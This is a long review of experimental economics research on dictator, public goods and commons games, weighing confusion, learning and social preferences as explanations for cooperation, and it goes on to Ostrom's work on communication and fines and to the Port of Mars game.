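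Harrison and El Mouden (2011), in *Exploring the Effects of Working for Endowments on Behaviour*, found much less. They gave 90 people between £2 and £10 each and let them donate any part of it to Oxfam. A third of them received the money without working. The others had to earn it by putting pipette tips into boxes or by holding a squat for as long as they could. The groups donated similar shares. In a second experiment, 72 people played five rounds of a public goods game in groups of three, and two thirds of them had to work for their third-round money. Again, the work had no clear overall effect. People who had never heard of game theory contributed less after the dull pipette task than after the squat, but with only 24 people in each condition, this could easily be chance.

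Working for the money may not have made participants feel more strongly that it was theirs. About 60% of the dictators who worked said they had earned the money, but only 40% felt they owned it, compared with a third of those who got it free. Harrison and El Mouden also cite a meta-analysis in which dictators gave less, on average, when they had earned the money. List's recipients had worked too, which gave his dictators a good reason to leave things as they were, but that reason doesn't apply when the recipient is a charity.

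Economists pay participants so that generosity costs them something. Brañas-Garza, Espín and Jorrat (2025), in *Paying £1(£5) or Nothing in Dictator Games*, tested whether small payments achieve this. They asked 1,195 people in Britain to divide £1 online. Some would receive the money for certain, some had a one-in-ten chance of receiving it, and for the rest the payment was hypothetical. All three groups gave about 42% on average. Four years later, 308 people divided £5 under the same conditions:

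| Payment | Average share given away |
|---|---|
| Certain | 31% |
| One-in-ten chance | 42% |
| Hypothetical | 41% |

People were less generous only when they were sure of receiving a sum that mattered to them. Many experiments don't offer such a sum, including Haesevoets and colleagues' public goods games, in which people played for a few cents.

Brañas-Garza and colleagues then asked another 299 people how likely it was that anyone would receive real money, when in fact nobody would. Among participants whose instructions called the payments hypothetical, fewer than 30% were certain that nobody would receive real money, and on average they put the chance of it at 30%. When the instructions said that the money was unfortunately not real, 70% were certain. The researchers suggest in the journal version (2026) that this misunderstanding may explain why earlier comparisons of real and hypothetical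 payment found so little difference.

### Playing a public goods game with computers

If people can misunderstand a sentence about payment, they can also misunderstand the payoffs of a public goods game. A selfish player should contribute nothing, which is the lowest amount the rules allow. Any mistake a selfish player makes is therefore a contribution, which the experimenter will count as generosity.

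*Cooperation in Public-Goods Experiments* (Andreoni, 1995) was the first systematic attempt to separate kindness from confusion. In one version of his five-person game, Andreoni paid players by rank. The lowest contributor in each round got 95 cents, the next lowest got 87 cents, and so on. The total was fixed, so contributing couldn't make the group richer, and Andreoni attributed any contributions to confusion. He compared them with contributions in a version where players also learned their rank but earned money in the usual way. He concluded that about half of all cooperation came from people who understood free riding but chose to cooperate out of some form of kindness. The method probably overstates confusion, because payment by rank is harder to understand and because a player might accept a low rank to help someone else.

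Houser and Kurzban (2002), in *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments*, used a simpler test. They placed each participant in a group with three computers. Before every round, they told the participant how much the computers would contribute in total, and reminded them that their own choice could not affect this. Nobody else in the group could benefit from a contribution, and each token contributed lost the participant half its value. Other participants played the same game with people. The table shows average contributions as a percentage of what players had:

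| | Round 1 | Round 10 | All rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| With people | 62% | 51% | 53% |
| With computers | 46% | 14% | 29% |

If people are equally confused when playing with humans and with computers, confusion accounts for 54% of the contributions to human groups. It can also explain the whole decline in those contributions, since contributions to computers fell by more.

The same numbers also offer some support for social preferences. The gap between the two conditions grew from 16 percentage points in the first round to 37 in the last, so whatever people gave for social reasons did not fade with experience. However, only 20 participants played with people, and their contributions fell unusually little. In most experiments, contributions are much lower by round ten, which leaves less giving for social preferences to explain.

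In *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments* (2016), Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West had 72 participants fill in Fischbacher and colleagues' contribution table for a group whose other three members were computers. About half qualified as conditional cooperators, the same share as in the original study, where the other members were people. Participants who misunderstood how to maximise their income cooperated more. In *New experiments challenge economic game assumptions* (2016), Burton-Chellew concludes that studying when and where people cooperate is more useful than sorting them into cooperators and non-cooperators.

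The 2016 experiment compared its participants with those in earlier studies. To compare people with themselves, Burton-Chellew, D'Amico and Guérin (2022), in *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference*, had 845 participants fill in the table twice, once for human partners and once for computers that contributed at random:

| | With people | With computers |
|---|---|---|
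| Conditional cooperators | 76% | 69% |
| Free riders | 10% | 17% |
| Other patterns | 15% | 15% |
| Average contribution | 34% | 30% |

Someone who cares about fairness and understands the game should cooperate conditionally with people and give nothing to computers. Only 7% of participants did this, while 65% cooperated conditionally with both. The layout of the table may be partly responsible, since participants may think that 21 rows with different averages call for 21 different answers. For 64 of the participants, the experimenters filled in the whole table with zeros. These participants could have left the zeros in place, but 70% changed them and paid to cooperate with the computers.

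People may contribute to computers without being confused. They may be so used to cooperating that they do it automatically, or they may suspect that the computers are really people. Burton-Chellew, D'Amico and Guérin reply that both explanations also cast doubt on what choices with human partners show. A habit that leads people to cooperate inappropriately with computers can do the same in a one-shot game with strangers, which is just as unnatural, and somebody who distrusts the instructions may suspect that their human partners are computers. This is a good reply to anyone who treats choices in the table as considered preferences. But a habit of cooperating would still be a lasting trait, and it might well affect how people behave outside the laboratory.

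Experience seems to matter a great deal. In the table, which participants fill in without any practice, contributions to computers were 89% as large as contributions to people. In Houser and Kurzban's repeated game, the figure was 74% in the first round and 27% in the last. Researchers like one-shot games because they remove selfish reasons to cooperate, but participants in these games have also had the least chance to understand what they are doing.

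### How learning could produce the decline

Fischbacher and colleagues attributed falling contributions to conditional cooperators reacting to free riders. The rival explanation is that players are selfish and uncertain, and learn from their own earnings. Burton-Chellew told PsyPost that such players continue what they were doing if their earnings rise and reverse course if their earnings fall.

In the four-person game where each player has 20 tokens and the marginal per capita return is 0.4, the other three players might contribute 30 tokens in total.

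1. A player who contributes 10 tokens earns 10 + 0.4 × 40 = 26.
2. If the player tries contributing 5, they earn 15 + 0.4 × 35 = 29. Their earnings have risen, so they cut further.
3. At 0 they earn 20 + 0.4 × 30 = 32.
4. If they had tried 15 instead of 5, they would have earned 5 + 0.4 × 45 = 23, and would have gone back down.

This player eventually contributes nothing, without caring what anyone else earns or even understanding the rules. The process is slow because the other players are changing their contributions too. A player who cuts 5 tokens gains 3, but loses that gain if the other three players together cut 7.5. If all four players cut from 10 to 5 at once, each earns 23 instead of 26, and each will wrongly conclude that cutting was a mistake.

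A learner can also look like a conditional cooperator. Suppose a player raises their contribution just as the others reduce theirs. The player's earnings drop, so they lower their contribution again, and an observer sees someone who gives less when others give less.

In 2013 Burton-Chellew and Stuart West removed the social side of the game. According to Live Science, they told some participants only that they could put money into a "black box" and would get some amount back. These participants contributed about as much as people in the standard game. Taken alone, this is weak evidence that the two groups had the same motives. People who know nothing about the box can only guess, and guesses spread evenly between nothing and everything average half, which is close to what people usually contribute at the start of a public goods game. A result that is harder to dismiss came when Burton-Chellew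 and West raised the multiplier until each contributed token returned more than it cost. Both selfish and generous players should then have contributed everything, but many held money back.

*Confusion and Learning in the Voluntary Contributions Game* (2012) also compared a game with very limited information to a standard one, but came to the opposite conclusion. It found that simple learning could not generate the pattern of contributions that researchers usually attribute to conditional cooperators.

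Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*, tested the two explanations by varying what players saw after each round, since learners need to see their own earnings and conditional cooperators need to see what others contribute. The 616 participants played nine rounds in groups of four. Some saw only their own earnings, some only the others' contributions, some both, and some neither.

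| Information after each round | Fall in contributions per round (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.0 |
| Others' contributions | 1.9 |
| Own earnings | 3.6 |
| Both | 3.4 |

Players who saw the others' contributions could have calculated their own earnings from them. If they had understood the game fully, being shown their earnings as well would have made no difference, yet contributions fell almost twice as fast among players who were shown both. This is strong evidence that learning from earnings speeds up the decline. Burton-Chellew and Guérin go too far in also describing the effect of seeing others' contributions as negligible, because only 21 groups saw nothing and the margin of error allows an effect of up to 2.2 points a round. Contributions still fell from 47% to 29% among players who saw only what others gave.

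After the game, most of these players described their motives as selfish. Fifty-four percent said they had wanted as much money as possible for themselves, and another 6% had wanted more than the others. Even in this experiment, which the sceptics designed, the other 40% claimed to care about something besides their own success. Twenty-eight percent said they had wanted to avoid unequal outcomes, and 12% had wanted to help the group.

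Burton-Chellew and West (2021), in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, looked for signs of learning in 237 published games. Learning should be faster in games where players can easily see how their own contribution affects their earnings, and slower where other people's choices obscure this effect. They found that contributions declined as the learning explanation predicts, and that the average fall was 2.4 percentage points a round.

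### What participants understand

The most direct way to test for confusion is to explain the game fully. Experimenters in Munich did this with 93 undergraduates in groups of three. About half received standard instructions. The others read an extra paragraph explaining that contributing nothing would maximise their own income whatever the others did, and that the group would earn most if everybody contributed everything. It also warned that anyone who contributed more than the others would end up with less than they did.

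| | Standard instructions | Best choices explained |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperators | 60% | 67% |
| Free riders | 13% | 18% |
| Ordinary one-shot contribution (out of 20) | 9.2 | 8.0 |
| Average over ten rounds (out of 20) | 9.1 | 7.5 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. People who had just read that contributing would cost them money still gave away 40% of it, which is hard to explain if confusion is the main reason for contributing. The comparison between the two groups is less conclusive because the experiment was too small to reliably detect a fall of less than 3.8 tokens, or about 40%, in the one-shot contribution. The extra paragraph also didn't significantly improve students' answers to questions about the payoffs, so some of them may not have taken it in.

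An experiment that varied the financial incentives is further evidence against pure confusion. Conditional cooperators matched other people's contributions only when doing so made the group richer. Someone who simply copied others, or thought copying was profitable, would have had no reason to make this distinction.

In 2024 Guangrong Wang and colleagues made participants pass a quiz before they could play. Afterwards, only 2.5% in one study and 4% in another answered wrongly when asked what contribution would benefit them most if the others contributed 30 units. Participants also contributed more when playing with people than with computers. Wang and colleagues concluded that social preferences, not confusion, drive contributions to human groups.

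Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, pointed to another result from the same work. After passing the quiz, 74% of participants in the second study gave the wrong answer when asked whether the most profitable contribution depends on what others contribute (it does not). This question differs from the quiz question because a player can know that zero is best when the others contribute 30 and still believe that some other amount would be best if the others contributed 60. They add that some players may think their choice can influence what others do in the same round. They also cite an experiment with 2,042 people in which about 40% failed a question like the quiz question, which is the easier of the two.

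Wang and colleagues answered in their title that experimenters should minimise confusion "rather than" use it "to explain cooperation" (*Reply to Strømland et al*). That is sensible advice for future experiments, but it doesn't help interpret past ones. The students in Fischbacher and colleagues' experiment passed a test of understanding, but nobody asked them the harder question. Asking people whether they understood is no substitute. In *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation* (2024), only 2.8% of participants reported not fully understanding the task.

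The harder question doesn't identify everyone who makes mistakes, either. Only 153 of Burton-Chellew and Guérin's 616 participants answered it correctly, and of those, 105 contributed to a group of computers before the main game and 75 did so after it. Even after the game, then, about half of the people who could state the rule acted against it, which suggests carelessness, habit or some other motive besides a false belief about the payoffs.

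If people learn that selfishness earns more money, veterans of many experiments should also be more selfish than beginners. *Does Experience Affect Fairness and Reciprocity in Lab Experiments?* (Medda, Pelligra and Reggiani, 2016) compared 67 people who had taken part in 31 experiments on average with 67 who had taken part in three. It found no significant difference in the dictator, ultimatum and trust games or the prisoner's dilemma. But it cites work by Anna Conte and colleagues in which people who had previously played a public goods game or a prisoner's dilemma contributed less to a public good, so people may learn about a particular kind of game rather than about experiments in general.

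### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Supporters of social preferences can still argue that many people knowingly pay to help strangers. The Munich students did so after reading what it would cost them, and by the last round Houser and Kurzban's participants were giving far more to people than to computers. Sceptics can still argue that a contribution in a standard game measures this motive poorly, and that learning causes much of the decline in contributions that others attribute to disappointed cooperators.

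A better test would combine the Munich experiment with the computer experiments. Researchers would randomly assign participants to play with people or with computers, and would explain the best choices to half of each group. They would also need to check understanding with both of the disputed questions. The main explanations predict different effects of explaining the game:

| Main reason for contributing | Contributions to computers | Contributions to people |
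|---|---|---|
| Confusion | Fall towards zero | Fall towards zero |
| Concern for others | Fall towards zero | Mostly stay |
| A habit of cooperating with any partner | Mostly stay | Mostly stay |

Each explanation is probably partly right, so the experiment would need enough people to measure how much of the behaviour each accounts for. If contributions varied as much as they did in Munich, researchers would need about 340 people to detect a two-token fall with either kind of partner, and about 1,350 to detect a one-token fall. Running the game for ten rounds would also show whether people who understand it from the start still reduce their contributions when others free ride.

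## The view that games test rules rather than measure people

Some researchers treat a game as a small model of a situation, such as a fishery or an irrigation system, and change one rule at a time to see what difference it makes. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how people share forests, water and fish, used games this way. Researchers who take this approach mostly leave aside what a contribution reveals about the person who makes it, the question that interests both supporters of social preferences and sceptics.

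Much of the sceptics' case doesn't apply if only the difference between two versions of a game matters. In Zurich, the option to punish raised strangers' average contribution by 7.8 tokens. If people were equally confused in both versions, punishment caused that increase even if everything they gave without it was a mistake. But confusion can differ between versions. For instance, a rule that lets people talk also lets them explain the game to one another.

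On this view, a game hasn't failed if how people play is only weakly related to how they live. The effect of a rule is a difference between averages, and it would be just as large if the generous players were stingy at home. A very effective rule may even erase the differences between players, and if everyone cooperates, their choices can't predict who gives to charity.

A rule's effect should be the same inside and outside the laboratory. In *Why Do We Need Laboratory Experiments in Political Science?*, Ostrom (2008) therefore presents her experiments as part of a larger programme of theory and field research. In *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons*, Ostrom (1998) cites a comparison of over 100 irrigation systems in Nepal, in which crude works of mud, rock and sticks supported better harvests than concrete and iron ones run by national agencies. She takes this as evidence that farmers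 can govern a resource themselves. But farmers may have organised mainly where water was easy to manage. Experimenters can rule out that kind of explanation by randomly assigning rules to groups.

### Which situation a game should model

Critics who say that games don't resemble the real world often don't say which part of it they mean. In *Preferences and constraints*, Pisor, Gervais and colleagues (2020) ask whether it is a market, a house of worship or a group of people working together. Anthropologists don't expect what they observe in one of these settings to hold in the others, so it would be odd to expect a single game to match them all. Pisor and colleagues want to measure people's preferences, but they agree that researchers should start with a question about a particular setting and then build a game to suit it.

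Anonymous play shows how people treat someone they know nothing about, because it removes the influence of the recipient's character, past favours and the prospect of repayment. Their behaviour may reflect local norms for dealing with strangers. An anonymous game can't show how people treat their neighbours, and in a village where people rarely meet strangers, it may not correspond to anything in their lives. The anonymity is also incomplete, because villagers know that the other players must be among the people taking part.

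Experimenters can relax anonymity in steps. If they hide the giver but identify the recipient, they can study how giving depends on who receives. On the Fijian island of Yasawa, Matthew Gervais showed players photographs of people from their own community. His players were two to three times as likely to relate the games to their daily lives as people in neighbouring communities who played anonymous games. They were also more generous and more punitive than players in anonymous games.

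Cody Ross used the same method with 93 people in a fishing community on Colombia's Pacific coast. They could give coins to people in the photographs, take coins that he had already placed there, or pay to reduce someone's total. Ross compared their choices with the food and money that residents gave one another in daily life. In both, gifts went mainly to relatives, friends and members of the same ethnic group. People who were short of food gave less than others in daily life but gave as readily as anyone in the game, where Ross supplied the coins. When players could take coins, they tended to take from the wealthy and spare people who couldn't work.

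Pisor and colleagues conclude that games can reveal what people would do if they had fewer constraints. But if a match with daily life shows that the game is valid, and a mismatch shows a hidden preference, no result can count against the game. Their advice to decide in advance which constraint to relax, and to interview players afterwards, helps somewhat. Most of the Colombian players said they saw the games as a chance to "do the right thing". They may well have wanted to help the poor, but Levitt and List would expect the same answer from people who felt morally obliged to be generous because a researcher was recording their choices.

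### Sharing a resource with talk, fines or both

In *Covenants with and without a Sword*, Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) asked whether people who share a natural resource can keep agreements that no outside authority enforces. The philosopher Thomas Hobbes thought they could not, and the "sword" of the title is the power to punish. In a conference version of the paper, Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1991) described their laboratory as "designed to parallel the decision environment" of many such resources.

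Eight players each received either 10 or 25 tokens per round. A token earned a fixed 5 cents if the player invested it privately. Players could also invest in a shared resource, which paid well at first but less per token as the group's total investment rose. According to *Common-Pool Resources and Institutions* (Ostrom, 2002), the group earned the most when it invested 36 tokens in the resource. In the Nash equilibrium, each player invests 8 tokens, for a total of 64, and the group gets 39% of the best possible return.

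These figures fit a simple formula in which each token in the resource earns a quarter of a cent more than one in the private investment for every token the group's total is below 72.

| Group's tokens in the resource | Gain per token over private investment | Gain for the whole group |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | 9 cents | $3.24 |
| 64 | 2 cents | $1.28 |
| 72 | 0 | 0 |
| 80 | −2 cents | −$1.60 |

If seven players invest 8 tokens each and the eighth invests x, the eighth gains x × (16 − x)/4 cents, which is highest when x is also 8. So when all eight players invest 8 tokens, none can gain more by changing only their own investment.

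The formula also shows why cooperation is harder when players have 25 tokens than when they have 10. Suppose a group agrees to invest 36 tokens, with four people investing 5 each and four investing 4 each. A player who promised 4 gains 36 cents by keeping the promise, 75 cents by investing 10 tokens, and a dollar by investing 20. Only players with 25 tokens can invest 20. Ostrom compares them to farmers who cut trees with chainsaws instead of handsaws.

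Groups first played ten rounds without talking. In some experiments they then left their computers before each further round, sat facing one another and discussed what to do. Afterwards they went back and made their decisions anonymously. Game theorists call this cheap talk and predict that it will change nothing, because nobody can enforce a promise. In other experiments, players could pay a fee, between 5 and 20 cents, to fine someone between 10 and 80 cents. The table gives Ostrom's 2002 figures for players with 25 tokens, as a share of the greatest possible gain:

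| Rules | Share of possible gain | Share after fees and fines | Promises broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| No talk, no fines | 21% | | |
| One discussion | 55% | | 25% |
| Discussion before every round | 73% | | 13% |
| Fines only | 37% | 9% | |
| One discussion, then fines | 85% | 67% | |
| Discussion, then a vote to adopt fines | 93% | 90% | 4% |

With 10 tokens, groups that talked before every round got 99% of the possible gain, compared with 34% without talking. Groups that had to pay for the chance to talk still got about 80%. Ostrom's 1998 paper gives different figures for some conditions, which suggest that talking helps even more. With 25 tokens, for example, it reports slightly below zero for players who couldn't talk and 62% for those who talked repeatedly.

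Players used the discussions to work out the best total investment, divide it among themselves and promise to stick to their shares. Afterwards they saw only the group's total, so they couldn't identify a cheat, but complaining that "some scumbucket is investing more than we agreed upon" was often enough to make the cheat keep to the agreement again.

Talking does more for players than clear up confusion about the best strategy. Ostrom describes an experiment by Moir (1995), who simply told players which joint strategy would earn the group the most. The players changed their investments, but only for the next round. Isaac, McCue and Plott had found in 1985 that the same kind of information made no difference in a public goods game. Players evidently needed to make an agreement and see others keep it.

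When players could fine each other but not talk, the fines did harm overall. Players mostly fined heavy users of the resource, and they fined more when fining was cheaper. But they fined so often that the costs outweighed the gains, and a few people who had been fined seem to have taken revenge on light users, whom they suspected of fining them.

The results for fines combined with talk are harder to interpret. Players could see how much each person had invested, listed by computer number, when fines were possible, but only the total when they could only talk. The extra information may therefore explain part of the rise from 55% to 85%. The groups in the last row of the table also selected themselves. Experimenters invited six groups of experienced players to vote on fines, and four adopted them. The two that declined got 56% of the possible gain and broke 42% of their promises. Choosing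 their own rules may have made the four groups more cooperative, but it may also be that groups that get on well are the ones that can agree on fines.

The rounds without talk also support treating games as models of situations, but for a different reason. They suggest that a theory can predict how a group will fare even when it describes none of the members correctly. Groups with 10 tokens came close to the predicted 39%, yet in many experiments no individual player followed the equilibrium strategy. Players said they used rules of thumb, such as investing more whenever the resource had just paid over 5 cents a token and less whenever it had paid under 5. Investment therefore rose until returns collapsed, then fell, then rose again. Peter Deadman (1997) programmed software players with similar rules of thumb and got the same cycles and the same gap between 10-token and 25-token groups.

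### What happens when talk stops

Real resources grow back, and people can watch each other using them. In *Motivational foundations of communication, voluntary cooperation, and self-governance* (2021), DeCaro, Janssen and Lee used a game with both features. Marco Janssen and others had developed the game for a study with Ostrom. A 2010 press release gave that study's result in its title, *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems*.

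In one game, four players move around a field on a screen and collect tokens worth 2 cents each. A round starts with 169 tokens and lasts four minutes. New tokens appear faster near other tokens, and none appear once the field is empty. A group that grabs everything at once collects about 232 tokens. If its members wait two minutes and then thin out the clusters slowly, they can collect 548.

DeCaro and colleagues recruited 164 students in 41 groups. Each group played three rounds without messaging, three with it and three more without it. In the middle phase, players could send text messages for five minutes before each round and during play. Groups destroyed the resource in the first phase and did far better once they could message each other. Their harvests did not fall significantly when the experimenters turned messaging off. In the last phase, groups collected 358 tokens a round on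 average, about 40% of the way from the total they would get by grabbing everything to the best possible total.

People behaved very differently in the first and last phases, even though the rules were identical. What they had agreed and experienced in between must have mattered, so the rules in force at a given moment can't fully explain what a group does. Average trust in the group rose from 2.5 to 5.4 on a seven-point scale during the talking phase, and groups with more trust collected more afterwards (a correlation of 0.63). Some of the improvement may also have come from practice, because every group played the phases in the same order and none went without talk throughout.

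Thirty-two groups divided the field into private plots, and others agreed to wait or to harvest in a checkerboard pattern, but none of these strategies was clearly better than the rest. Groups collected more in the last phase if all their members had taken part in decisions and if they had relied more on praise than on shaming and threats. In one less democratic group, a player broke a tentative agreement to divide the field and carried on after the others shamed and warned them. Two of the others then took the player's tokens as punishment, and soon everyone was grabbing whatever they could.

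DeCaro and colleagues admit that they can't firmly establish cause and effect, because they let groups run their own discussions. A 2015 experiment by DeCaro and others, which used the same game with 40 groups, provides better evidence. Some groups voted on conservation rules, while others had rules imposed on them by the experimenters. Some groups of each kind could enforce the rules with fines. Cooperation improved greatly with a vote and fines, and moderately with a vote alone or imposed rules alone. It did not noticeably improve with imposed rules and fines. Fines therefore seem to help people uphold rules they chose, but not rules imposed on them.

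Janssen (2022), in *Communication and Trust in a Commons Dilemma Experiment*, built a computer model of the 2021 game. Each simulated player's trust depends on messages and on how others harvest, and that trust affects how fast the player moves and collects tokens. Janssen adjusted the mix of players until the model matched the 41 groups as closely as possible. The best match had a few altruists, a few selfish players and a large majority of conditional cooperators who responded to inequality and to talk.

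This mix of players is similar to the one Fischbacher and colleagues found with their contribution table. But Janssen used the data to choose the mix, so the model's fit shows only that such people could have produced the results, and other mixes might do nearly as well. The model also counts against the view that games test only rules. Deadman could reproduce play in games without talk using crude rules of thumb, but Janssen explained the effect of talk with assumptions about what people care about.

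### How a trusting context changes the choice of solution

Many shared problems can be solved either collectively or privately. Farmers who need pollinators can all leave some land wild, or each can hire beehives at greater expense. Lo Iacono, Sonmez and Fairbrother (2024), in *The effect of trusting contexts in social dilemmas*, tested whether people are more likely to choose the collective solution after learning that the people around them can be trusted.

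Researchers recruited 371 Americans online, in 70 groups meant to have six members each. Participants first played 15 rounds of a trust game with changing partners, in which the investor sent either everything or nothing. The researchers randomly gave some groups payoffs that rewarded trust and others payoffs that discouraged it. After each round, players learned what percentage of their group had trusted and what percentage had repaid trust. Investors trusted 72% of the time in groups whose payoffs rewarded trust and 40% of the time in the other groups, while trustees repaid trust 65% and 46% of the time, respectively.

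Everyone then played the same second game. Over ten rounds each player received 100 units, worth $10, and could put them in a private pool, put them in a group pool or keep them. Players lost whatever they had kept unless their private pool reached 60 units or the group pool reached 240. In a group of six, an equal share of the group pool is 40 units, so a player who relies on the group can keep 60 units, compared with 40 for a player who fills a private pool. A free rider keeps all 100 if the others fill the group pool. But if two of the six free ride, the other four must contribute 60 each to fill it, the same amount each would need for a private pool.

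The two sets of groups began alike and diverged from the third round. On average, players in high-trust groups put 1.2 more units per round into the group pool and 1.2 fewer into their private pools. Their groups were 34 percentage points more likely to reach the collective target and wasted 57 fewer units. Lo Iacono and colleagues had also expected more free riding in high-trust groups, where there was more to exploit, but found no difference. The margin of error was about plus or minus 0.6 units per round, so they may have missed a small difference.

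Researchers can use games to learn how rules change what people expect of one another, without measuring lasting traits. In one experiment, two sets of groups were treated the same except for the payoffs in their first game. Players in the high-trust groups later reported more trust in the other participants, but not significantly more trust in people generally, and their views on environmental policy were no different.

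Lo Iacono and colleagues also suggest that governments might subsidise private solutions, such as electric cars, in communities with little trust, and collective ones, such as public transport, where trust is high. That is a lot to extrapolate from 15 rounds with strangers. Their experiment also fixed the cost of the private solution at one and a half times an equal share of the cost of the collective one. Jörg Gross and Carsten De Dreu had earlier shown that people choose the collective solution more often when the private one costs relatively more. If both cost each person the same, people would have little reason to depend on others, and trust might matter much less.

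### Whether a rule has the same effect elsewhere

The same difficulty applies to any comparison of two rules. Even with random assignment, the effect of a rule may depend on features that were the same in every group, such as the payoffs or the kind of people taking part.

Punishment is the clearest case. It increased cooperation without communication in Fehr and Gächter's public goods game, where the cost and benefit of contributing a token don't depend on how much others have contributed. Cason and Gangadharan (2016), in *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance*, tested punishment in a game where costs and benefits change with the total, as they do with most real resources. They found that punishment did not increase cooperation, whether or not players could also make agreements, and that agreements worked significantly better. Someone who had studied only the simpler game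 would have recommended the wrong rule for a fishery.

The players can affect a game's outcome as much as the payoffs do. In Herrmann and colleagues' experiment, giving players the same option to punish each other raised contributions in Boston but not in Muscat. Even a flawless experiment in only one of those cities could have led a researcher to a conclusion that was false in the other.

Pisor and colleagues point out that such differences may arise because people in different places have different preferences, or because they understand the same sparse instructions differently, especially where they seldom deal with strangers or money. The second possibility complicates tests of rules, because the same change to the instructions may change the game differently in each place. Researchers can adapt a game to each place so that people understand it the same way, but then they are no longer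 repeating exactly the same experiment. Pisor and colleagues accept this and expect tailored games to show effects in the same direction, but not necessarily of the same size.

For some rules, such as punishment, even the direction of the effect is uncertain. Talk has a better record in these experiments, where it helped with small and large endowments, face to face and by text message. But most of the evidence here comes from small groups of students in the United States who had no history of conflict and stood to lose a few dollars. To judge whether talk would help a particular fishing village, a researcher would also need to know whether the villagers trust one another enough to believe each other's promises.

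## The view that groups need richer games

Talk made a large difference in the commons experiments, but it was often the only part of ordinary group life they included. Everyone held the same position, knew the payoffs and had nothing to trade. Designers of serious games think that researchers who use only such simple games miss much of how groups come to cooperate. In a real group, people have different jobs and need things from one another, so they bargain. Unexpected things happen, and people care about the outcome for reasons that have little to do with money.

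The clearest gap in simpler games is surprise. In *Collective Action within an Environment of Unknown Unknowns* (2024), Janssen, Balakrishna and colleagues review experiments in which players faced random shocks to a resource or didn't know how much the group had to contribute. Uncertainty made people cooperate less in most of these experiments, but the players always knew what kind of event could happen. Janssen and colleagues wanted to study "unknown unknowns", events that people can't list in advance, let alone give odds for. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (2025) makes the related argument about payoff-table games that nobody facing climate change can work out the odds as a poker player can. Both studies use a game called Port of Mars, the 2025 one with language models as simulated players.

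### How Port of Mars works

Artists, game designers and scientists at Arizona State University spent two years developing Port of Mars. *Keeping Up Shared Infrastructure on a Port of Mars* (Janssen, Gharavi and Yichao, 2020) describes the original version as a card game. Five players take the roles of a politician, a pioneer, a researcher, an entrepreneur and a curator who are among the first people to live on Mars.

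Each player receives ten "time blocks" per round and secretly decides how to spend them. Each block can either add one point to System Health, which represents the condition of the settlement's air, water, food and buildings, or go towards the player's own ambitions. System Health starts at 100 and falls by 25 every round through wear and tear. If it reaches zero, everyone dies and nobody wins. If the settlement survives, the player with the most points for personal accomplishments wins.

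Each of the five players has 10 blocks and must give up five just to offset the wear. The group normally draws one event card per round, but it draws two if System Health is below 65 and three if it is below 35. Some cards are harmless or helpful, but a crop failure lowers System Health by 20 points, and offsetting that takes four more blocks from each player.

Low investment therefore does more damage as time goes on. If everyone invests three blocks a round, System Health falls by 10 each round. Even if no event did any harm, the group would start drawing two cards in round three and three in round six, and would be dead by round nine.

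Players also have to bargain, because accomplishments require combinations of five kinds of influence card and no player can produce all five. The politician spends two blocks on a governance card and three on a culture or legacy card, but can get science and finance cards only by trading. Each player's deck also contains two accomplishments that reduce System Health instead of using the player's own resources. Players in the first study called these "dirty" cards, and later players called them "screw cards".

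The game thus has the conflict of interest that was missing from Almås and Giæver's start-up game, but it lacks a clear prediction of how selfish players would act. Janssen and colleagues found it too complex to calculate a Nash equilibrium. Selfish players also have a reason to invest in System Health, since nobody can win if everyone dies, so investing is weaker evidence of concern for others than contributing in a one-shot public goods game.

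They simulated thousands of games with simple strategies instead of making a prediction. When no simulated player used dirty cards, fewer than half of the groups collapsed as long as they aimed to keep System Health at 50 or more. When players did use dirty cards, groups had to aim for 70 for the same result. The simulated groups agreed on a target, so the results show how much groups need to invest to survive, but not what selfish players would do.

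### Why some groups survived

The rules were almost the same in the two studies with human players, but the results were very different:

| | Pilot, 2019 | Tournament, 2021–22 |
|---|---|---|
| Players | 95 students | 205 students |
| Setting | Card game with a moderator | Online game with text chat |
| Groups that survived | 18 of 19 (95%) | 15 of 41 (37%) |
| Rewards | $10 gift card for everyone, a magnet if the group survived, a water bottle for the top scorer | High scorers in surviving groups advanced, and the champion won $1,000 |

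Most pilot groups agreed to keep System Health high enough to avoid a second event card, though they didn't know what the cards would do. Only one group deliberately let it drop, to see what would happen. In the tournament, 15 of the 26 groups that died never replaced all the System Health they had lost in a round.

People may find it harder to let down someone in the same room. The moderator may have helped players understand the game, or the prize may have made them more competitive. These all changed at once, so nobody can tell which mattered.

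The tournament study compared groups that survived with groups that didn't. The researchers excluded eight games in which a software player had replaced someone who disconnected or did nothing for five minutes. Of the remaining 33 groups, 11 survived. Players in the surviving groups had a higher social value orientation, measured as an angle, with an average of 32.6 degrees compared with 29.1 in the other groups. The researchers classed 87% of players in surviving groups as prosocial, and 80% of the rest. The groups did not differ significantly in gender, patience, willingness to take risks or concern for the future.

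This evidence is weaker than it may seem. The five members of a group share one outcome, but the statistical test treated all 165 players as independent. The 3.5-degree difference in orientation between the two sets of groups is also small. Across 1,083 individual decisions, Janssen and colleagues found that a player whose orientation was 10 degrees higher invested about 0.17 more blocks per round, other things being equal. At that rate, a 3.5-degree difference would add only about 0.3 points to a group's System Health per round, against 25 points of wear. Prosocial players may have helped in other ways, such as by persuading others to invest, but their own extra investment can hardly explain why their groups survived.

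Luck also affected which groups survived. Eight of the 15 surviving groups never faced an event that seriously reduced System Health, so they needed less cooperation.

Surviving groups also typed 10.5% more words per round, and 32% more in rounds when events reduced System Health by at least 10 points. Talking may have helped them survive, but players may also stop typing once their group looks doomed. In the experiments by Ostrom and by DeCaro and colleagues, the experimenters decided when people could communicate, so those results give reason to think that talking helps. In Port of Mars, every group could chat throughout and chose how much to do so. To find out whether chat helps a settlement survive, researchers would have to switch it off for randomly chosen groups.

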